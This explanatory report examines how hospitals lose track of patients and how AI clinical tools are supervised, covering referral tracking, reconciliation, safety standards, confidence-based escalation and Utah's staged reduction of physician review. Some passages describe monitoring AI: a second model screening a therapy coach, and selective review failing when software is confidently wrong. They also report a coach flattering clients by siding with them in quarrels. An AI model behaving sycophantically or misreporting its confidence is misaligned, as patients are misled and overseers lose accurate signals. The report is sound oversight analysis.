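Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, kept every human step and added an automated check. Its tool, AI Consult, reviews the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only when it detects possible errors. Penda's Robert Korom told TIME it was like a senior doctor going over a trainee's plan.

OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the project, reports that in a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Independent physicians identified the errors by reviewing records from a random sample of about 5,700 visits. Because the tool also improves the notes, some of the difference may come from better record-keeping rather than better care.

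A later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the one in which clinicians often disregarded red alerts, measured patients' health instead. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with AI support (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0 percent). The two groups had different mixes of clinics and clinicians, and after adjustment the odds ratio was 0.77, in the tool's favour. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit. The researchers estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They could not trace 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, enough to hide a small difference in either direction.

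An expert panel did rate diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, which cost about four cents per patient. Senior author Bilal Mateen calls the result "reassuring but also sobering" in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). His colleague Alastair Denniston points out that many people who visit a clinic would recover anyway, so even much better reasoning may barely change outcomes.

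If AI Consult misses an error, the patient still gets the care that the clinician would have given without it, an advantage of Penda's approach that the averages don't capture. This advantage disappears if clinicians come to depend on the tool, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise.

### Better diagnosis than doctors

The largest claimed advantage over doctors is in diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a system called MAI-DxO, which The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes as an orchestrator running a simulated panel of clinical experts. In the test, the system and the physicians could each ask for more information about a simulated patient, order tests and revise their diagnosis as results came in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*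 (2026) gives the share of cases diagnosed correctly:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use textbooks and online references. Without these, they scored 22 percent on the hard cases. They worked alone, though a hospital would usually call in specialists for cases this difficult. Still, many patients see only one generalist, and the 33-point gap on emergency cases is too large to dismiss. A wrong diagnosis can leave a patient without the care they need, just as having no appointment can.

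However, the simulation leaves out most of the ways patients go missing. Every test that the doctor or the software orders comes back with a result, whereas at VA thousands of orders went into a queue that no clinic could see. Every simulated patient stays until the end of the case, can always supply the next piece of information, and needs no interpreter. In the invented case of the woman with blood in her urine, the doctor suspected the right disease at once, but she was lost because of an old phone number.

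Many patients can still be lost after a correct diagnosis. Suppose 100 people have a serious illness, and 70 percent of those correctly diagnosed get treatment. If physicians correctly diagnose 47 of them, 33 get treated, compared with 56 if software correctly diagnoses 80. That is a large improvement if the software performs as well on real patients. But 24 people would then have a correct diagnosis and no treatment, up from 14 with physicians, and a hospital that measured only diagnostic accuracy would count all 24 as successes.

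In a different study, a model outperformed doctors. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai, calls the model "quite accurate" in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), but says the open question is how to bring it into clinical work in ways that improve care. AI advice to triage nurses also ranks patients well, but no one has shown that fewer patients come to harm as a result. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

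### One fault, thousands of patients

Critics of automation can accept all these results and still object that averages do not show how software fails. A faulty rule mishandles every patient it applies to in the same way, whereas clerks forget different patients on different days.

Suppose a hospital arranges 50,000 follow-ups a year and its clerks forget 2 percent, or 1,000. New software misses 0.5 percent, or 250, so the hospital loses 750 fewer patients a year. Then an update makes the software drop a tenth of all bookings for three months. That loses 1,250 patients, which cancels 20 months of gains. Whether the hospital should have bought the software depends less on its usual error rate than on how quickly someone notices the bad update.

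Defenders of automation can fairly point out that manual work can also fail for everyone at once, as it did on the ward with no clerk. A software fault also usually leaves a record of the cases it affected. Once VA knew about the unknown queue, it could list the orders in it, and Dartford could identify the 31,000 records that its rule had closed. Pauline's hospital had no way to list the people whose follow-ups its clerks had forgotten. But such a record is useless until somebody looks for it, and the fault in England's screening invitations lasted 16 years.

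The other objection is that results from a narrow, closely watched task may not carry over to ordinary use. MASAI tested one AI product in one country's screening programme, with radiologists who had learned to read mammograms without it. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors seemed to find fewer growths without software after a few months of using it. If the same happens to mammogram readers, the single reader who remains in 2035 may be a weaker safeguard than the one in the trial. The trial's researchers also traced interval cancers, which a hospital that buys the software may not do.

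### What the successful systems have in common

| | What the software took over | What people still did | How a missed case comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Second reading of most mammograms | A radiologist read every image | Researchers counted cancers for two years |
| Diabetic eye screening | Reading the photograph | Staff took it; a specialist examined abnormal cases | At a later check, or when sight worsens |
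| NHS skin assessment | Ruling out moles it rated harmless | Staff photographed moles; dermatologists saw the rest | When the patient returns, or in cancer records |
| Penda | Nothing | The clinician made every decision | Researchers followed patients for 14 days |

In each of these systems, the software makes a limited assessment of a patient whom staff are already seeing. MASAI's software did not select which women to invite, and IDx-DR does not maintain the clinic's list of people with diabetes. If the software produces no result, a member of staff is still expecting one. Dartford's rule had much broader power, because it could remove a patient from the list that staff would have used to notice that the patient was missing.

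The software also passes doubtful cases to a person who can act on them. High-risk mammograms go to two radiologists, and suspicious moles go to a dermatologist. With Australia's aged care tool, by contrast, an assessor who doubts the result has to accept it.

The benefit of automation depends as much on how well the human service was working beforehand as on the software. Automated eye checks made such a large difference because only 22 percent of the comparison group had an examination. In a clinic where nearly every patient already sees a specialist, the same software would prevent few missed visits, and the one in eight cases it misses would matter more.

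Only MASAI fully meets the hardest condition, which is following the software's cleared patients long enough to learn which of them were ill. The skin programme needs that follow-up most, because a patient can leave it without any specialist having seen the mole. Someone also has to pursue the flagged patients. The software had detected the abnormal eye results of nine young people with no recorded visit to a specialist, but they still needed someone to notice that the appointment had not happened.

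## How can a system be built so that a lost patient is noticed?

Closed-loop tracking makes someone responsible for noticing when an appointment is missing, as the nine young people's visits to an eye specialist were. The order or referral stays open until a person confirms that the care took place, so if a patient drops out of the process, an overdue item appears on somebody's screen.

### Following one referral to its end

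The invented woman with blood in her urine lost her place because she did not answer a text sent to an old number. With closed-loop tracking, her referral would pass through five states. The deadlines here are only examples:

| State | What confirms it | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Her doctor signs the referral | The doctor's practice | Same day |
| Received | The hospital returns a receipt | Hospital referral office | Next working day |
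| Booked | She accepts a date | Booking clerk | Three days later |
| Attended | The clinic checks her in | Clinic manager | Day of the appointment |
| Result read | A named doctor signs the result and records the next step | The consultant | Two days after the result |

Confirmation has to come from whoever receives the work. VA's new EHR showed orders as successful based only on the doctor's signature. If it had required a receipt from the clinic, an order in the unknown queue would have stayed marked "sent" and become overdue the next day.

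The woman's referral would stall before it was marked "booked". After three days a clerk would see it on the overdue list and could try her landline or ask her doctor for a newer number. The clerk might still fail to reach her, but the referral would stay open and her doctor could see why.

The system should keep tracking the patient after she is marked "attended", because her scan could show a tumour in a report that nobody opens. A doctor could also open the report and forget to act, so the last state requires a recorded next step.

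Regenstrief Institute, an American research organisation, reports that between a third and half of referral loops never close, and that physicians named EHRs that cannot communicate with one another among the main barriers. Where the doctor's software cannot accept a receipt from the hospital's, someone has to phone. IHI's *Closing the Loop*, a guide to managing referrals, reports that almost half of American malpractice claims over missed or delayed diagnosis in outpatient care involve a failure to follow up. Claims are a poor sample of errors, since few injured patients sue, but they do show that a broken loop can harm patients.

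CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, advises clinics to measure the percentage of loops they close and to track no-shows, cancellations that nobody rebooked and referrals that nobody scheduled. Listing these three groups separately makes sense because a patient who missed an appointment may need transport, while one whose referral nobody scheduled only needs a clerk to book the appointment.

### Refusing an order that cannot arrive

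A faulty order is easiest to fix while the doctor is still looking at it. VA's old EHR did not accept a signature until the order was valid. When the doctor signs, the software checks that the chosen clinic exists, that it accepts this type of order and that the order includes the necessary details. If a check fails, the doctor sees what is wrong. A menu that lists only working destinations is better still, because fewer orders then fail the checks.

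Besides being annoying, this check can lead a hurried doctor to pick any clinic the software accepts, which sends the order to the wrong place. That is still better than the unknown queue, because staff at the wrong clinic can see the order and send it back. Blocking an emergency order is more dangerous, so urgent care needs a way round the check, such as a phone call to a person who can take the order.

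Checks at entry also cannot catch faults that arise later. A clinic that was valid on Monday may close on Friday, and a message can get lost between two computers that are both working properly.

### Counting what went in and what came out

Reconciliation catches those later losses. At every step, the items already waiting plus the new arrivals should equal the items that left plus those still waiting. If the two totals differ, an item has gone missing or been counted twice.

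Suppose doctors sign 200 referrals to a hospital on a Monday. On Wednesday evening, a clerk checks what has become of them:

| Step | Went in | Accounted for | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, then received | 200 | 194 received | 6 |
| Received, then graded for urgency | 194 | 171 graded, 12 returned for more information, 9 awaiting a grade | 2 |
| Graded, then booked | 171 | 140 booked, 30 on the waiting list | 1 |

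Nine patients are missing, and no single screen would have shown this, because the referral office dealt with everything it received and the booking office worked through everything on its list. The clerk now has nine names to follow up and knows the step at which each was lost. If six patients go missing between the same two computers every day, the connection is probably faulty, and an engineer should check it.

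Totals alone can mislead. If the 194 referrals received included three duplicates, nine patients would be missing at the first step instead of six. The clerk has to match referrals one by one, using a number assigned to each, much as the British receptionists did with their log books. The list of what was sent must also come from the sender. VA could not say how many displaced appointments had failed to reach its rebooking queue, because the queue was its only list of those appointments.

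Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, traced such a loss at a VA hospital to a software configuration error. The software was supposed to alert primary care clinicians when a test found blood in a patient's stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer, but more than a third of the positive results never reached them. An observer could easily have blamed the clinicians for ignoring their alerts. After the hospital corrected the error, the share of positive results without timely follow-up fell from 29.9 to 5.4 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, but the drop was immediate and large, and it is easy to explain how the correction would have caused it.

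Some losses show up only in national counts, because each practice has too few to notice. In England, a monthly comparison between the people using a practice and the people on the screening systems could have exposed the missing screening invitations in 2008.

Reconciliation cannot find a referral that nobody made. Pauline's consultant appointments existed only as text in a discharge notice, so a count of bookings would have balanced. To count such plans, the hospital would need the doctor to record each intended follow-up as an order when the patient goes home.

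### Rules that leave care open

Dartford's software discharged the patient unless someone chose otherwise. A safe default leaves the patient's care open, and the software closes it only if a person confirms the closure or the hospital tells the patient.

Dartford could have kept its six-month rule and changed only the last step, so that the software put the patient on a list of proposed closures. Checking 31,000 records at two minutes each would have taken one full-time clerk about 28 weeks. That is an expense, but the trust ended up examining those records anyway. If every record is left open, obsolete entries accumulate and make it harder to spot the patients who are still waiting.

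The confirmation must involve some checking. A clerk who approves 400 closures with one click is like the insurance doctors who signed off claims in batches. The system could require the clerk to select a reason for each closure, such as "treated elsewhere" or "consultant discharged", and offer "did not respond" only after someone has tried a second way of reaching the patient.

Telling the patient works only if the message arrives. If the rule is loosely written, another text to the woman's old number would satisfy it. The hospital could write to her home address and copy in her doctor, who may be seeing her soon about something else. In England's exercise to clear GP lists, patients can still be removed because they didn't reply.

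### Queues that somebody owns

Some items will always fail a check or miss a deadline. Software usually sends them to an exception queue, a list of cases that a person needs to handle. VA's "unknown queue" was such a list, but the hospital's staff could not open it.

A workable exception queue has a named owner, a deputy for when the owner is away, a limit on how old any item may become, and an alarm when the list grows. By Little's law, the average length of a stable queue equals the number of arrivals per day multiplied by the average number of days each item waits. If 10 referrals a day fail a check and staff resolve each in two days, the queue holds about 20. If the owner then goes on leave and the deputy can clear only eight a day, the queue grows by two a day and reaches 60 after four working weeks. An alarm at 30 would go off after the first week, when the manager could still fix the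 problem by lending someone for a few afternoons.

A queue needs a limit on the age of its items as well as on its length, because a queue of 20 may contain 19 new referrals and one from last spring that everyone finds too awkward to deal with. An alarm for an unusually short queue is also useful. If 10 items normally arrive each day and none has arrived since Tuesday, the feed has probably broken, but without an alarm the owner may think it is just a quiet week.

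The alarm should also go to someone else if the person responsible for it ignores it. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 review, describes a randomised trial in which software and record reviewers looked for delayed follow-up. The researchers emailed the patient's clinician, then telephoned, and finally informed the clinical director. Patients got more timely follow-up and diagnosis, but many clinicians did not respond. The review concludes that such schemes need back-up strategies.

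### Giving the patient a date

All these measures depend on the hospital's records, but a patient with a date and a phone number can notice a failure that the records do not show. The woman's doctor could have given her a printed sheet before she left the office: "The hospital should contact you by 14 March. If you have not heard by then, ring this number." The sheet would have worked even if the number in her file was wrong, and it would have prompted her to ring while she was assuming the hospital was busy.

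The date matters because people report that something hasn't happened only if they expected it, as the VA and screening cases showed. The phone number must reach someone who can look up the referral and book an appointment. That person should also log the call as a possible failure, which staff at Pauline's hospital did not do.

A system should rely on patients only as the last safeguard, because some are too ill to ring, cannot read the sheet or do not want to be a nuisance.

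### Looking for silent failures before launch

A hospital cannot guard every step equally, so before launch it needs to decide where a hidden error would do most harm. Engineers use a method called failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways each step could fail and scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detectability. On the last scale, 1 means that someone will certainly notice and 10 means that probably nobody will. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number. For the invented hospital, it might look like this:

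| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booking system is down for a morning | 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| An unanswered text closes a referral | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| The same, but the doctor gets a daily list of closures | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 |

If the team scored only severity and frequency, the outage would get 30 and the closed referral 32, and the team would probably work on the outage because everyone remembers the last one. Adding detectability puts the closed referral far ahead because it is hard to notice. With the tracking measure in the third row, the text goes unanswered just as often, but someone is now likely to see the result.

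The numbers are guesses, and multiplying them can rank a minor problem above a fatal one. A rare but fatal failure that scores 10, 1 and 5 comes to 50, while a common nuisance that scores 2, 9 and 4 comes to 72. A sensible team looks at every severe failure, whatever its combined score. The team also includes the clerks who will use the software. In the case of the three-year-old's MRI scan, the booking staff might well have asked where to write their notes.

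### The English and American safety standards

England has required some version of this work since 2009. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, practices and care providers that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks throughout development, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The central document is the hazard log, which NHS England's *Clinical Safety* says must track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring.

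The organisation that installs the software must then make its own risk assessment. This is essential because the risk of losing patients often depends on local conditions that the software's maker cannot know in advance. A six-month closing rule is fairly safe in a hospital that sees everyone within four months, but dangerous in one with a nine-month wait.

The standards' legal force is less clear than it should be. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required", but according to the national review, health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Newer laws allow for a duty to comply, including for IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers in future revisions of the standards.

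NHS England held eleven focus groups between January and July 2025. Participants wanted the standards to stay mandatory but found serious gaps in their coverage of AI, interactions between complex systems and work that crosses organisations. They also asked for stronger monitoring after launch and considered the means of enforcing compliance insufficient. The weakness in monitoring seems the most serious for lost patients. Dartford's rule became dangerous only when waiting times rose, so it could have passed even a perfect assessment on launch day. The consultation on revising both standards had a closing date of 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

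The American equivalent is the *SAFER Guides*, a set of checklists healthcare organisations use to assess their own EHRs. The 2025 edition has eight guides, including ones on test results and their follow-up, communication between clinicians (such as referrals), and order entry. The guide to organisational responsibilities now includes AI. Hospitals must attest "yes" to the guides to avoid a cut in their Medicare payments. CMS's *CY 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Requirements* (2026) specifies the 2025 edition, although the government's page for the guides still has a note that Medicare's rules refer to the 2016 one.

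An attestation is weak evidence of safety. Under CMS's *2026 MIPS Promoting Interoperability Clinical Data Registry Reporting Measure*, individual clinicians confirm that they completed a yearly self-assessment, but a practice could complete one and change nothing. In the hospital programme, a hospital can earn 30 points for "electronic referral loops" by sending health information and by receiving and reconciling it, but none of the scored measures tracks whether the referred patient was seen.

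### What tracking achieved in trials

Most trials of tracking concern abnormal test results, and they suggest that a list of overdue patients achieves little unless someone acts on it.

Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues (2023), in *A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up*, randomly assigned 44 American primary care practices to four approaches. Software searched the practices' records and found 11,980 people who were overdue for follow-up of abnormal cancer screening results. The first group of practices carried on as usual. The second got EHR reminders that closed when the patient completed the recommended test. The third added a letter after two weeks and a phone call after four. The fourth also had a navigator, who phoned patients still overdue after another four weeks and helped with problems such as transport or housing.

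The reminders alone made no difference. Within 120 days, 22.7 percent of patients in the practices that used only reminders had completed their follow-up, compared with 22.9 percent under usual care. Adding letters and calls raised the figure to 31.0 percent, and adding the navigator as well raised it only slightly more, to 31.4 percent.

An Australian trial, *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, tested software that searched general practice records for abnormal blood results and recommended further tests. The practices also received training and support. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that these practices followed up 76.2 percent of flagged patients, compared with 70 percent in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 2.6 percentage points (confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9), so the software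 may have had no effect.

Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024), in *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, gave VA hospitals search software and six months of coaching, and let each choose its own improvements. Eleven completed the programme. Follow-up of results suggesting bowel cancer changed by −0.78 percentage points, and of those suggesting lung cancer by +0.36. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. Ten hospitals chose to give patients better access to their results, and six tried to reduce the number of notifications sent to clinicians. None set aside time for clinicians to review results and act on them. These choices may explain much of the lack of improvement, although the pandemic also disrupted the trial.

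Murphy and colleagues' 2015 trial, which the 2019 review also covers, had the most encouraging result. Reviewers checked the records that the software flagged and told clinicians about confirmed delays. By the end, 73.4 percent of patients whose clinicians were told had received a diagnostic evaluation, compared with 52.2 percent of those whose clinicians were not. For suspected bowel cancer, the median time to evaluation fell from 200 days to 104.

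| Trial | What was added | Followed up with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and colleagues | Reminders in the EHR | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| Atlas and colleagues | Reminders, a letter and a call | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| *Future Health Today* | Recommendations, training and support | 76.2% | 70% |
| Murphy and colleagues | A person confirmed the delay and told the clinician | 73.4% | 52.2% |

The rows are not comparable because the trials followed different patients for different lengths of time. Within the rows, the clear gains came when a person contacted the patient or the clinician about a specific overdue test.

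That contact takes staff time. In the trial by Atlas and colleagues, practices that used letters and calls gained about one extra completed follow-up for every 12 overdue patients. If a call takes ten minutes, including failed attempts, each extra follow-up takes up to two hours of work. That seems like little work to follow up a possible cancer, but study staff made the calls, and an ordinary practice would have to find or hire people to make them. About 69 percent of patients in those practices had still not completed their follow-up after 120 days. The software had also excluded 727 people from the trial because they spoke neither English nor Spanish.

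The lists contain many errors. Researchers in the same trial checked the records by hand and found that about 3,800 of the 11,980 patients did not belong on the list. Some had already had the follow-up, some had a previous cancer diagnosis, and others had left the practice. A clinic that phones from an unchecked list would make nearly a third of its calls to the wrong people, and alarm some of them. Waiting until a test is clearly overdue also prevents unnecessary calls. Almost 11,000 other patients completed their follow-up before the software would have listed them, so nobody had to call them.

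## Which cases should go to a clinician, and when can review be reduced?

Clinicians have limited time to check software outputs, so a health service has to choose which ones they review. Clinicians can approve every output before it takes effect, review only the cases that the software flags, or audit a random sample afterwards. The choice matters most for patients whom the software has rated as safe to wait, because nobody else is due to see them soon.

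### Ten missed emergencies among 8,910 contacts

In a hypothetical example, an advice service uses triage software for 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are emergencies. The software rates 90 of the emergencies as urgent and misses 10. It also rates 1,000 other contacts as urgent, and nurses soon find that those patients can wait. It rates the remaining 8,910 contacts as non-urgent, including the 10 missed emergencies.

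| Non-urgent contacts that clinicians read | Number read | Missed emergencies among them | Share clinicians catch | Emergencies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,910 | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| The tenth with the lowest confidence scores | 891 | 7 | 80% | 5.6 |
| A random tenth | 891 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |

The catch rates are assumptions, and 60 percent is generous compared with the study in which physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed replies. The rise to 80 percent assumes that clinicians read more carefully when they have fewer cases and are more likely to find a missed emergency. About one contact in 127 in the low-confidence tenth is a missed emergency, compared with one in 891 overall. At two minutes per contact, reading every contact takes 297 hours and reading only the low-confidence tenth takes 30. Clinicians could spend five minutes on each of the 891 contacts in that tenth and still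 finish in 74 hours.

Only full review gives every patient a chance of rescue. Three of the missed emergencies lie outside the low-confidence tenth, so a clinician who reviewed only that tenth would never see them. Full review also shows a hospital what kinds of error a new tool makes, before anyone knows which cases to flag. But Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that as software improves, the reviewer's job turns into watching for rare errors, which people do badly. And if nothing takes effect until a clinician approves it, a patient with a missed emergency waits in the queue behind patients with sore throats, because nothing marks the case as urgent.

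Reviewing the low-confidence tenth of cases finds almost as many emergencies and saves 267 hours. Clinicians could use those hours to see patients, which would probably do more good than finding 0.4 more emergencies.

A random audit rescues few patients. It is useful mainly for measuring the software's performance, because it includes cases that the software did not flag as uncertain and can show whether the software has got worse. Even for this, a tenth is a small sample, and about 35 percent of the time it would contain none of the 10 missed emergencies. If the software had missed 28, the sample would still contain none of them about one time in 20, so one clean audit gives a manager little reassurance.

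### When confidence is a poor guide

The case for selective review depends on 7 of the 10 missed emergencies having low confidence scores. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the low-confidence tenth would contain one missed emergency, like a random tenth, and clinicians would find 0.8 on average instead of 5.6. If all 10 had high confidence scores, clinicians would find none. They would still work the same hours and clear the same queue, so the service would look just as safe.

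This can happen with real software. In the psychiatric triage test described earlier, the chatbots gave "high" confidence to all 23 of the emergencies they underrated. A score calculated another way might do better, but a service needs to test it before relying on it.

To check whether low scores identify the emergencies that the software misses, the service has to count how many of those emergencies had low scores. It must find them by some route other than selective review, such as hospital records or a random audit. In selective review, clinicians read only cases with low scores, so every error they find will have a low score.

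### What should send a case to a clinician

A confidence score is only one possible trigger for escalation. Others catch different errors, and each has a gap:

| Trigger | Invented example | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-flag symptom | Chest pain with sweating | Someone who calls it heartburn |
| Low confidence | Two urgency levels score almost the same | Anyone the software is confidently wrong about |
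| Conflicting data | The patient's dose differs from the pharmacy's record | Someone whose records all repeat the same mistake |
| Repeat contact | A third call in two days about a child's fever | A parent who gives up after the first call |
| Patient's request | "I want to talk to a nurse" | Someone who believes the wrong advice |

If a service uses several triggers, one can identify a patient whom another missed. The repeat-contact rule is especially useful because it works even when the software misinterprets the symptoms or the parent describes them poorly. But software that assesses each call separately will not detect that a call is the third, so someone has to link the calls.

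Utah's prescription pilots use several of these triggers. Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service run by Doctronic. The patient photographs the label or bottle, and the system compares the photo with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah, according to the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

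Patients in the pilots can ask for a person at any point without giving a reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that companies must treat escalation as the tool working correctly, and that the agreements are written so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot, by contrast, earn a share of the money their refusals save.

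Under the renewal agreement, though, if the software cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, it displays an apology and an email address for technical support. Someone whose blood pressure tablets run out on a Friday evening then has no prescription, and no clinician knows about it. A failed identity check is a good reason not to issue a medicine automatically, but the case should go to a person who can resolve it.

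### What a handover needs

An escalation can fail even after the software has correctly flagged a case. Suppose a man tells a chatbot on a Friday evening that his heartburn has spread to his jaw. The software flags a possible heart attack and sends the case to a "clinical team" inbox that nobody opens until Monday.

In a proper handover, the case goes to a named nurse on duty, who has perhaps five minutes to accept it before it moves to the duty doctor. The man sees at once that he should call an ambulance, so his safety doesn't depend on her reply. She can read his own messages as well as the software's summary, which might not mention his jaw. She can also send the ambulance herself if he hasn't called one.

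The nurse's authority matters as much as the information. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that an overseer must be able to recognise when to act and have the control to do it. They warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. Australia's aged care assessors could recognise when to act but lacked the control to do it.

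As with any exception queue, the case should stay open until the nurse records what she did.

### A doctor watching every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested close to the most intensive supervision possible. Between April and November 2025, one hundred patients at a Boston primary care clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses. Each patient had an urgent care appointment within the next five days. A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

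The researchers told the supervisors to stop a chat if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. The supervisors stopped no chats, but they stepped in with remarks three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. A report of zero stops is therefore accurate but leaves out two conversations in which a doctor thought the patient needed to hear more about emergencies.

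The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not speak English as their primary language. Even so, two people with excluded problems, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, got as far as starting a chat because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. A trigger for conflicting data is meant to catch cases like these.

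The clinicians who saw the patients received a transcript and summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either. Those patients still got their appointment, so little was lost. In a service where the transcript was the only warning of an emergency, a patient could die because no one had read it.

This level of supervision takes more physician time than an ordinary visit, because one doctor watches the chat and another clinician sees the patient. It suits a first trial, when nobody yet knows how the software behaves with real patients, but no clinic could sustain it for long.

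### A second model checking 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, has an AI coach that talks to clients between therapy sessions. It holds too many of these conversations for people to supervise them live. Scult and colleagues describe how the company oversaw 352,649 of them over about ten months.

Clinicians do much of their work before any client logs in. Psychologists write the automated coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, adjust treatment or handle a crisis. They also test it on simulated clients. In one test, the client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed medicine.

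A separate language model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the chat, displays the 988 crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. The therapist has access to the conversation and decides whether the client can use the coach again. But Scult and colleagues do not report how quickly therapists respond, and a therapist may not see an alert sent at night.

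Afterwards, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection. They prioritize safety alerts, read more of the conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long, and read a random sample of unflagged ones.

Human reviewers found problems that the automated checks had not prevented. The safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's threshold. The coach was also siding with clients in quarrels with friends and family. Reviewers traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the coach's model received, and the company reduced that amount.

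Clinicians judged flagged conversations to be of lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. The scores therefore help choose what to read, but a fourfold difference can still leave most of the poor conversations unread. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 20 percent of the flagged conversations are poor, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Then 20 poor conversations are flagged and 45 are not. Scult and colleagues do not give the numbers needed to calculate the actual split, nor do they report how many crises the safety model missed. Three of the five researchers work for the company and a fourth advises it, so an independent count of missed crises would be useful.

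### How Utah plans to reduce review

Utah can temporarily set aside some of its own rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In these pilots, a physician checks everything at first, then checks less as cases accumulate.

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a Utah pilot that uses AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, with daily reviews. The pilot is limited to adults and to skin-applied treatments such as creams, and it excludes tablets and severe acne.

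The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter process, in which two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To reach the next stage, the company needs at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should always block a prescription. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and eventually audit at least 10 percent each month.

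Doctronic's renewal pilot has a longer schedule. The original agreement required physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review the next 1,000 after renewal, and then check 5 to 10 percent each month. The state later changed the first threshold to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines. This was sensible because 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets would have shown very little about how the software handles blood thinners.

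In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the renewal pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the risk to patients at the time, but the board was concerned that the AI would eventually renew prescriptions without enough oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, likewise objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

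Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, takes a middle position. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says that most of the medicines in the renewal pilot are low risk, but that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone planned. Utah has since approved AI renewals of some psychiatric medicines and, in the acne pilot, new prescriptions.

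The companies argue that the existing process is not very careful either. In its proposal, Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and that people stop taking medicines when renewals are slow. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than a busy doctor who approves renewals without asking. But early in the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

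### What a clean record can prove

If physicians review the first 100 acne prescriptions and find no errors, the software could still be making some. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

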